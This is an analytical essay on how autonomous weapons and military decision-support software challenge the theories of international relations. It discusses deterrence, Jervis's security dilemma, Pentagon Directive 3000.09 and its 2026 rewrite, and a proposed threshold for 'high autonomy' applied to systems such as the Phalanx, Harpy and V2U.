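# Autonomous Military Systems and the Theories of International Relations

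## What theories of international relations assume about who decides

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another, including why they fight, how they avoid fighting, and when they cooperate. Its theories grew out of wars and crises in which people made the decisions. A cabinet met, a general passed on an order, and a ship's captain chose whether to fire. Autonomous military systems move some of the perceiving, judging and acting from people to machines. They include autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and decision-support systems, which are software that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides.

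Scholars have begun to ask how autonomous military systems affect their explanations of international relations. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) reviewed nine schools of thought, including realism, feminism and green theory, and expected AI to increase disagreement between them because each starts from different axioms. Others describe a crisis of explanation across the whole discipline. How seriously these systems challenge a theory depends on what it assumes a decision-maker must be able to do, which varies greatly between theories.

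### The basic vocabulary

Most of the theories start from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. No court can send the police after a government that breaks a treaty. Realists conclude, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, that world politics is a self-help system in which each state is responsible for its own survival. Many theorists also treat the state as a unitary actor, which means they assume, for simplicity, that it behaves as one decision-maker with one set of aims. For example, "France feared Germany" is shorthand for what a great many French ministers, officers and voters thought and did.

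Anarchy gives rise to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis turned the idea into a model in 1978. For example, when a government buys missiles because it fears attack, its neighbours can see the missiles but not the motive. One way to stay safe is deterrence, which means preventing an action by convincing the other side that it will fail or do it more harm than good. A deterrent threat needs credibility, the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out what it threatens or promises. To gain credibility, governments send signals, which are acts or statements meant to tell another state about their intentions or resolve, such as moving an aircraft carrier or recalling an ambassador. Escalation is a rise in the level of a conflict, through heavier weapons, new kinds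 of target or more countries in the fight.

### Realism, with psychology and without it

Realists stress competition in world politics. The older version, classical realism, begins with human ambition and fear. Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, wrote that the growth of Athenian power frightened the Spartans into war. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, wrote that people attack others for gain, safety or reputation.

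The best-known modern statement comes from Morgenthau, in *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, the opening chapter of his textbook. He held that politics obeys laws rooted in human nature, and that human nature has not changed since the philosophers of ancient China, India and Greece. His statesmen pursue interest, which he defined as power. To explain a policy, the analyst takes the place of a statesman facing a particular problem, works out the rational alternatives, guesses which one this statesman would pick, and checks the guess against what happened. "We look over his shoulder when he writes his dispatches," he wrote. Morgenthau knew that real leaders stray from the rational course through prejudice, weakness or the need to please voters. He compared his theory to a painted portrait and the actual record to a photograph, so a leader who acts irrationally does not refute it.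 But his method requires a decider whose thoughts another person can think over again, and it is far from clear how anyone would do that with a targeting algorithm.

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, removed most of the psychology and explained the broad pattern of world politics by anarchy and the distribution of capabilities among states. Waltz borrowed his reasoning from economics. Firms that lose money go under and others copy the ones that prosper, so the survivors come to look alike, whatever their owners' character and whether or not anybody understands why. Similarly, states that neglect their defences lose wars and influence, and balances of power form even if no government wants one. Waltz's argument needs states that want to survive and enough competition to punish those that act as if they don't, but he wrote that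 he did not need to assume that every state behaves rationally.

The simplicity of Waltz's theory limits what it can explain. States disappear far less often than firms go bankrupt, so selection pressure on states works slowly. Waltz was also explaining patterns that last for decades, and he did not offer a theory of what one government will do in a particular crisis.

### Voters, institutions and shared meanings

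Liberal theorists look inside the state. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens with a say over war will hesitate to start one, because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. Later liberals added international institutions, meaning treaty bodies, inspections and regular meetings. These give governments information about one another and a reason to keep their promises, since they will need each other's cooperation again. In liberal theory, the decision-maker must answer to people who suffer when things go wrong. The process also takes time, because parliaments debate and inspectors write reports.

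Constructivists hold that states' interests and identities come out of their dealings with each other. Alexander Wendt observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than five hundred British ones do. The number of warheads can't explain this, because what the weapons mean to Americans depends on the long history of Americans and Britons treating each other as friends. A constructivist's decision-maker must therefore share meanings with others, such as recognising a white flag as a surrender or a certain weapon as one that decent states do not use. Constructivists would care that software could follow a rule against firing on white flags without understanding surrender.

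### War as a failed bargain, and deterrence

War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Rationalist theorists have to explain why the two sides fail to reach it. James Fearon gave the standard answers in 1995, chiefly that each side has private information and a reason to bluff about it, and that neither can trust the other's promises. The decider in these accounts has stable preferences, weighs its likely losses and revises its beliefs when it learns something, but it does not need to feel anger or fear.

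Deterrence theory applies the same kind of reasoning to threats. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) starts from the general rule that a government becomes less likely to choose an option if the expected losses rise or the chance of success falls. If both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, a potential attacker expects retaliation to be more likely and more damaging. A deliberate nuclear attack therefore becomes less likely, as does escalation to all-out war after an accidental missile launch. But the same premises imply that limited wars become more likely, because neither side expects the other to bring about its own destruction over a small one.

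All of this works only if somebody does the sums, and does them before acting.

### What the decider must be able to do

The crisis that Allison studied shows how many assumptions such an explanation relies on. In October 1962 the United States found the Soviet Union building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers spent most of a week considering six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. The Air Force could not guarantee that a strike would destroy every missile, and an effective one would have taken at least 500 sorties. Kennedy chose the blockade.

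On the standard account, the blockade was a rational move. Washington wanted to get the missiles out, and both governments had an enormous amount to lose. The blockade was meant to show determination without being an attack, and it relied on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to read it that way. It gave him time to turn his ships around without humiliation. It also depended on crews on both sides following orders from their capitals. If any one of these five conditions is missing, the explanation fails, and for a different reason in each case.

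The six bodies of theory lean on the five conditions to very different degrees:

| Theory | Has aims | Suffers costs | Interprets the other side | Has time to reconsider | Controls the forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical realism | Essential: ambition, fear, power | Yes, prudence weighs them | Yes, a statesman's main skill | Useful, since prudence takes thought | Taken for granted |
| Structural realism | Survival is enough | The state can lose; nobody has to feel it | Hardly, copying others will do | Not needed | Taken for granted |
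| Liberal theory | Formed by domestic politics | Essential: those who pay restrain leaders | Yes, with help from institutions | Essential for debate and inspection | Essential for accountability |
| Constructivism | Formed through interaction | Secondary, though shame counts | Essential | Meanings change over years | Needed if acts are to express policy |
| Rationalist accounts of war | Essential: consistent preferences | Essential | Essential: beliefs must respond to evidence | Enough to exchange offers | Essential for keeping promises |
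| Deterrence theory | Essential: something it hates to lose | Essential | Essential | Essential for holding back | Essential, for striking and for refraining |

Autonomy cannot threaten all the theories equally. If a navy hands its decision to fire to software that reacts within seconds, this interferes with the assumptions in the last three columns, which Waltz barely uses. Other navies will copy the software if it wins battles, and the navy will suffer if it loses them, so his argument is largely unaffected. Deterrence theory is affected far more, because a threat is supposed to work by giving the other side a chance to reconsider. The effect on the cost column is harder to judge. A missile has nothing to lose, but the government that owns it does, and that government may have weighed the costs when it delegated the decision, that is, when it authorized the machine to act without asking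 again. For a constructivist, a single fast incident may matter less than how people interpret it afterwards.

### Doubts that are older than AI

Human governments did not meet these conditions even before autonomous machines. Allison told the tidy story of the blockade to show how much it leaves out. In this kind of explanation, which he called Model I, the analyst sees what a government did and infers the purpose that would make it sensible. Someone watching a chess game on a screen, without seeing who moves the pieces, would likewise assume a single player. After several games, the viewer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine (Model II), or several players with different goals who haggle over every move (Model III).

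Model II bears most directly on machines. Large organisations act through standard procedures and rehearsed routines, and Allison calls a cluster of these a "program", in both the theatrical and the computing sense. Leaders can choose which program to start and make small changes to it, but they cannot rewrite it on the day. They can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what the organisation does. His most striking case is Pearl Harbor, which he took from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, news of a change in Japanese codes, and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A unitary, rational navy would have had its ships out of the harbour and patrols in the air, but the Navy followed the same routine on the 7th as it had on the 6th.

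Allison described his propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less", and admitted that nobody had yet done the studies of foreign-policy organisations that Model II needed. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work. He granted its influence, but argued that it neither explains the missile crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Model II is therefore unfinished as a rival theory. One can still accept its core observation that armed forces ran on preset programs, which their leaders struggled to alter, long before software controlled any weapon.

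Robert Jervis questioned another assumption, that leaders read the other side correctly. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that leaders fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. He cited an experiment in which people viewed playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. They found these cards harder to recognise than ordinary ones, and some at first mistook them for ordinary cards. Jervis thought that relying on existing beliefs could be reasonable, because evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous and a minister who changed his mind with every new report would be ineffective. He argued that Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each new German action to what they already believed, although Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong.

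Two of his hypotheses are especially relevant here. Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, and as more centralised and coordinated, than they are. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that whatever the other side's agents did was official policy, so both grew more suspicious. A government could make the same mistake with a patrol drone, by assuming that someone had ordered its actions when nobody had.

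Jervis also cautioned that findings about individual psychology should be applied to organisations only with great care. He added that a leader who corrects for the bias towards suspicion will not necessarily be better off, since trusting an aggressor may do more harm than a needless quarrel.

### Rationality without a mind

Allison and Jervis asked whether real governments choose rationally, while other Cold War thinkers changed what counted as rational choice. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, traces this change to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised game theory in 1944, and military problems drove much of its early development, including work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US armed forces.

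A rational player in this theory has consistent preferences over both gambles and certain outcomes. Amadae describes a traveller choosing between a sure trip to Singapore and a lottery ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. If *u* measures how much she values each city, she should take the sure trip exactly when *u*(Singapore) is greater than 0.2 × *u*(London) + 0.8 × *u*(Cairo). It doesn't matter why she likes Singapore or whether she has ever thought about it.

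Under this definition of rationality, a procedure can be rational. Amadae lists four criteria for a computable procedure: it consists of a finite set of exact instructions, it always gives the same result in a limited number of steps, a person could carry it out without a machine, and whoever carries it out need not understand it. She notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook of game theory, already saw that both humans and artificial intelligences could meet the theory's requirements.

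The theory had difficulty with the threat it was supposed to explain, a government's threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Once the attack has come, deterrence has failed, and retaliation brings nobody back to life. A player who looks only at future consequences would not retaliate, and the enemy can work that out in advance. The philosopher Gregory Kavka built a puzzle with the same structure. Someone offers you a million dollars if you sincerely intend, today, to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the time comes to drink, so by then you have no reason to drink it. Since you can foresee this today, it is hard to see how you could form the intention at all.

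According to Amadae, strategists escaped the problem by preparing to fight and win a nuclear war at every level, so that the threat would no longer look pointless. She regards this as a disaster and blames a theory of choice that has no place for understanding. Her claim that the theory caused this change is the weaker part of her argument. By her own account, RAND's staff had grown disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s, domestic politics and the arms industry may have encouraged the same preparations, and Schelling and Jervis, who both knew game theory well, favoured restraint.

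Her conceptual point is much harder to reject. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* shaped deterrence theory, based the theory of strategy on behaviour that comes from "conscious calculation of advantages", in a passage that Allison quotes. The mathematics does not require the calculation to be conscious. A program that ranks outcomes consistently qualifies as a player, although it feels no fear, answers to no voters, and cannot recognise a white flag unless somebody has trained it to.

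## What counts as high autonomy in military systems

A program can qualify as a player in game theory without understanding anything, but its effect on relations between states depends on what an armed force lets it do. Autonomy varies in at least three ways, and the same weapon can have a lot of it in one respect and none in another. Weapons therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from rifle to robot soldier, though people often talk as if they could.

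### Task, supervision and discretion

Military systems differ in which tasks people delegate to them. A drone that crosses a continent by itself but needs human approval to fire is highly autonomous as an aircraft but not as a weapon. In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian operators still picked the final targets on their screens. But a drone that lost its radio link could correct its flight path, recognise and prioritise targets through its camera, and detonate on impact. Ukraine had delegated much of the flying to software while leaving most of the target selection to people.

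Systems also differ in the role they leave to a person. Military writers describe this role in terms of a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses the three usual phrases. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks and fires while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs nobody after activation. These phrases don't account for how much time the person has to act. A sailor may have a button to stop the gun, but he can do little except trust it when a missile is seconds away.

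Autonomy also depends on discretion, or how much the machine decides for itself about place, time and target. Suppose an air force sends a drone to attack any radar that switches on in one valley during the next ten minutes. It could send the same drone, with the same software, to attack any radar in a whole country over the next six hours. No human is in the loop in either case, but on the second mission the drone can do many more things that the air force did not foresee.

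A weapon's owners often allow it to do less than it can. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone identifies a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on both the machine's technical capacity and the choice to let it act. A change of orders could therefore move a weapon from one category to another overnight, and a foreign government could not detect the change by watching the weapon fly.

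### Three official definitions and what each one counts

The most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a policy that dates from 2012. It distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system, as already defined, can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its designers give operators a way to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
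- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

The Congressional Research Service and Just Security both treat supervised weapons as a middle category between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, but the glossary of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines them as a subset of autonomous weapons. By that definition, the United States has had autonomous weapons at sea for more than forty years.

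The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A missile sent after a tank column that a scout has filmed is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches a district for anything resembling a certain model of tank is autonomous, even if both missiles have the same design.

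Just Security describes a case that fits neither category well. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets, and the directive does not resolve the question.

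The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". That person does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, where or when. By this definition, some mines are crude autonomous weapons, since a vehicle's weight is a kind of target profile, but the Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines.

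Britain defined autonomy more narrowly than the United States. In doctrine from 2011, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action from several alternatives. Less capable systems counted as automated. The government could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, even though Royal Navy ships carried guns that the Americans would have classed as autonomous. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. British policy now focuses on the human role. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, gives the wording of the 2024 policy as "appropriate human oversight", within a wider doctrine of "meaningful human control".

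The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, flies to an area, detects enemy radars and dives into them. It would count as autonomous under the Red Cross definition and, as Just Security notes, arguably under the American one. It fell far short of the old British definition because it cannot understand the purpose of the war. A government can therefore honestly claim either that autonomous weapons are decades away or that they have existed for decades, depending on the definition it chooses.

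The British standard may also have aged in a way its drafters did not expect. In 2011, a machine that understood a commander's intent sounded like science fiction. The American company Scale AI now advertises "agentic warfare", in which AI systems work beside human staff to plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. It is debatable whether such systems understand anything, but the ability to work out how to reach a general goal is no longer remote.

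### US policy does not require a human in the loop

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not contain the words "human in the loop", and its drafters left them out on purpose, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text. A US defence official repeated a common but mistaken belief in June 2026 when he or she told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes.

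The actual requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz illustrates this with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American ships since 1980. A human normally controls it directly. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can follow, the operator switches the gun to automatic mode and it engages them by itself. The commander has authorised the gun's use and the operator has chosen the mode, so on Horowitz's account people have exercised judgment even though nobody approves each shot.

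Horowitz's harder example is a future missile that a pilot launches into an area where enemy jamming blocks all communication, so nobody can call it back. The missile turns on its sensor, uses image-recognition software to look for a target, and attacks what it finds. Horowitz considers this acceptable too, because an accountable person decided to launch it, just as a person decides to launch today's radar-guided missiles.

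Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

The word "appropriate" is the weak point. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard for an outsider to say what would break the rule. Horowitz's argument also addresses only whether somebody can be held to account for a strike. For the theories of international relations, it matters more whether anybody could have changed his mind before the strike took effect, and nobody could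 in the case of the jammed missile.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use these weapons.

It is hard to establish how far the United States has gone in practice, because officials have not publicly confirmed whether it has developed lethal autonomous weapons other than long-standing defensive ones like the Phalanx. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through the directive's review. Just Security knew of no report that the US had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official denial that it had.

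### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), an order to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command" and must fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

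The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have met the deadline by issuing a revision without announcing it. By law it must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but those committees don't have to tell anyone else.

Members of Congress worried about the rewrite from the start. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both from weapons and from software that recommends targets. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, which could lead allies to withdraw American access to their bases.

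The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would write the existing reviews into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also spell out "appropriate" judgment by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Read literally, these requirements seem to rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can stop after launch. Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it can hardly have meant to ban a whole class of them.

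The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed forbidding its use in nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced their own bills in the same weeks.

### Is the software the weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June order, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain" as the weapon, rather than the drone or missile that most readers of the directive picture. By "kill chain" they mean the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when and with what to strike.

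Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, sound sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot into a common picture, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, which would be unmanageable without software like this. The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. People still decide whether to strike in both systems, but CSIS expects software of this type to make that decision soon.

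The directive's test for autonomy concerns what the operator does, regardless of what the system is made of. If software selects a target and sends a drone to destroy it without human intervention, the software has selected and engaged a target. The drone itself flies to the coordinates it received, like any guided munition. An inspector who examined only the drone would find nothing autonomous about it and would miss the most important act of selection.

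This part of the case is sound, and it may not even need a new definition. The directive applies to "weapon systems" and refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that term, which includes a weapon's related equipment. But CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any software agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is far too broad, because it would include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. CSIS wants the broader definition as part of a drive to adopt autonomy faster, so its proposal is not a call for restraint. The proposal also needs to distinguish between levels of command, because the power to pick one truck differs from the power to pick a week's targets.

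### One engagement, an operation, or the decision to fight

A Phalanx in automatic mode has autonomy within a single engagement, where it selects which incoming missile to shoot first. Software that ran an operation would choose which bridges to destroy in a given week, in what order, and when to pause, which generals and their staffs now decide. The decision whether to fight another state at all, called the resort to force, is a level above both, and a head of government or a parliament normally makes it.

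Horowitz separates the first two levels and attributes much of the confusion about loops to mixing them up. He argues that even when no human is in the tactical loop, a human has approved the mission and sent the forces. The directive barely covers the third level because it governs weapons, not decisions to go to war. No government is publicly known to have given a machine the authority to start a war.

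The level at which a machine has authority, however, does not determine how much its choices matter abroad. If an uncrewed patrol boat sinks a foreign coastguard vessel in peacetime, its software has made only a small tactical choice, but the other government may treat the sinking as an attack by the state that owns the boat. The American and German governments drew similar conclusions about each other's agents in Samoa.

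### A threshold for high autonomy

In the study of international relations, it makes sense to call a military system highly autonomous when its own choices can alter relations between states before an authorised person can review those choices.

To count as highly autonomous, a military system must decide something important about the target, place or time that the person who activated it did not decide in advance. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates does not qualify, even if its navigation is sophisticated.

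The choice must also affect another state before anyone with the authority to stop or correct it has had a chance to do so. Reading the log afterwards does not count as review, and having a junior operator watch is not enough if only a minister may make the decision.

These conditions concern the assumptions that deterrence theory and rationalist accounts of war depend on most, which are that leaders have time to reconsider and that they control their forces. The same machine can therefore meet the conditions in one setting but not in another. A drone that selects a tank to attack without human input on an active front adds one more strike to thousands, while the same drone patrolling a disputed border in peacetime could start a crisis. A fixed list of forbidden weapons based on hardware would miss this difference.

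| System | Real discretion? | Affects another state before review? | High autonomy? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship's gun, automatic mode | Narrow: which incoming threat to shoot | Rarely, since it fires at things attacking the ship | Normally no | Strong: decades of open use |
| Harpy anti-radar drone | Yes: which radar, and when | Yes | Yes in a crisis; less clearly in a war | Strong on design |
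| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Reportedly yes | Yes, but within an existing war | Borderline | Weak: mainly Ukrainian intelligence |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone | Disputed | Possibly | Unresolved | Contested |
| Altius with operator approval | Little over the use of force | No | No | Moderate: company statements |
| Targeting recommender | Over what it proposes | No, if the review is real | No, with a caveat | Good on use, poor on how people review |
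| Automated cyber counter-attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical |

How much a commander delegates to the Harpy, an anti-radar drone, depends on the setting. In a war, the commander has already decided to attack the enemy's radars, and the drone only selects which ones. If the commander launches it during a stand-off, in case a radar switches on, the drone also determines whether an attack happens at all.

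Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack a target without an operator or radio link, which would make it one of the clearest cases of an offensive autonomous weapon in use. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and even if the drone can select its own targets, it may not do so on most flights. CSIS describes the V2U inconsistently, calling it "fully autonomous" right after stating that no one has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish.

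The evidence on the Kargu-2 is also inconclusive. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had picked its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing data link fits both accounts, since an operator could have chosen the target before the link went down.

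Targeting recommenders are the hardest systems to classify. They are decision-support systems, and they fall below the threshold because a person formally approves each strike. NOTUS writes that the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. At that rate, review could easily become a formality. The figure does not show that anyone approved strikes without looking, since many officers can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them weeks earlier. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, adds to the risk. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A careful reviewer working from the same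 records might also have approved that strike.

The cyber case meets both conditions more plainly than any of the drones, though it involves no explosives. Defensive software could detect an intrusion, trace it to a server abroad and disable that server without asking a human. The server might belong to a foreign ministry, or to a hospital whose computers the real attacker had hijacked. Its owner would feel the effect within seconds. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so such a program would not need to pass its reviews. There is no well-documented example of a government running one, and secrecy would make an example hard to find.

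### Uncrewed does not mean highly autonomous

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's purpose is to get drones and robots into all the services quickly and in large numbers, though its name might suggest a headquarters for machines that fight by themselves. The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation for it.

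The command's official mission statement became public in December, when Vincent (2026) described a leaked memorandum in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones. The statement does not require drones to select their own targets.

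Budgets blur the same distinction. MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* lists a $54 billion request for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", so a single figure covers both machines that may choose targets and machines that people steer. In April, the US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, set up its own autonomous warfare command, whose remit also includes semi-autonomous and unmanned platforms.

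The war in Ukraine shows that heavy use of drones does not require high autonomy. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, by CSIS's estimate, yet a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most of these drones become useless if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, which gives both armies a strong reason to hand more of the task to software. Hegseth presented the new command partly as a response to advances in AI-enabled targeting. The command may field highly autonomous weapons in time, but its creation is not evidence that the United States already has them.

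## Arms races and the security dilemma when capability lies in software

A rival government must decide now what to build in reply to the new American command, without proof that the command has highly autonomous weapons. It cannot see the most important features of the drones it is judging. This is a security dilemma, and Jervis's 1978 model explains when such a dilemma is mild and when it is dangerous.

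### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with existing weapons. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, each state can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the competition dies down. The second is whether states that only want to protect themselves buy different weapons from states that mean to attack. If they do, peaceful governments can recognise one another, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions while it is still arming.

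Together, the conditions produce four possible worlds. The autonomous systems in the table are examples, and some would belong in a different cell if the geography or their orders changed.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Example: long-range drones that can patrol a border or strike across it, if swarms can swamp air defences | A dilemma, but one that states can live with. Example: short-range attack drones over a fortified front, if they hurt advancing troops more than dug-in ones |
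| They look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: radar-hunting drones such as the Harpy | Doubly stable. Example: automatic guns fixed around a base |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Leaders believed that a quick attack would win, they saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, and they raised military spending sharply when their rivals did. Trench warfare proved them wrong about quick attacks, but only after they had acted on the belief. Governments today could make the same mistake with autonomous weapons, and race because they expect attackers to have the advantage, years before any war shows whether they are right.

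Autonomy could also move older weapons from one cell to another. In Jervis's example of a doubly stable nuclear world, both superpowers kept their missiles on submarines. Neither side's submarine missiles could destroy the other's, so each side could build more without alarming its rival. He added that very effective submarine-hunting would give attackers the advantage again. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn describes a proposal for such hunting, in which uncrewed vessels, aircraft and underwater sensors would search the ocean for nuclear submarines. He doubts it would be so simple, since someone would have to manage an enormous network and then strike every submarine it found.

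### What an inspector cannot see

Long before software controlled any weapons, people doubted that anyone could tell offensive ones from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that many cases were unclear but thought that physical facts settled others. A fortress cannot invade, and a short-range fighter cannot reach a distant capital. Even so, he noted that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, usually considered defensive, to cover its troops.

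Jervis also assumed that states would have time to respond to a threat. A state has to develop and field offensive weapons before it can attack with them, and that process is usually slow and hard to hide, so its neighbours get warning. Software can remove much of this warning.

A state could keep 500 patrol drones near a disputed border, with software that confines them to its own side and requires an operator to approve every shot. An overnight update could delete the boundary, load a list of the neighbour's radars and let the drones carry on when jamming cuts the radio link. The engines and warheads would be unchanged, so neither a satellite photograph of the base nor a visual inspection of the hangar would reveal the update.

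Autonomy does not determine whether a weapon is offensive. A sea mine needs no operator but cannot seize territory, while a bomber whose crew follows strict orders can destroy a city. But autonomy probably matters more to an attacker, whose drones must fly far from home through the defender's jamming. A hidden change from supervised to independent operation can therefore also turn a defensive system into an offensive one.

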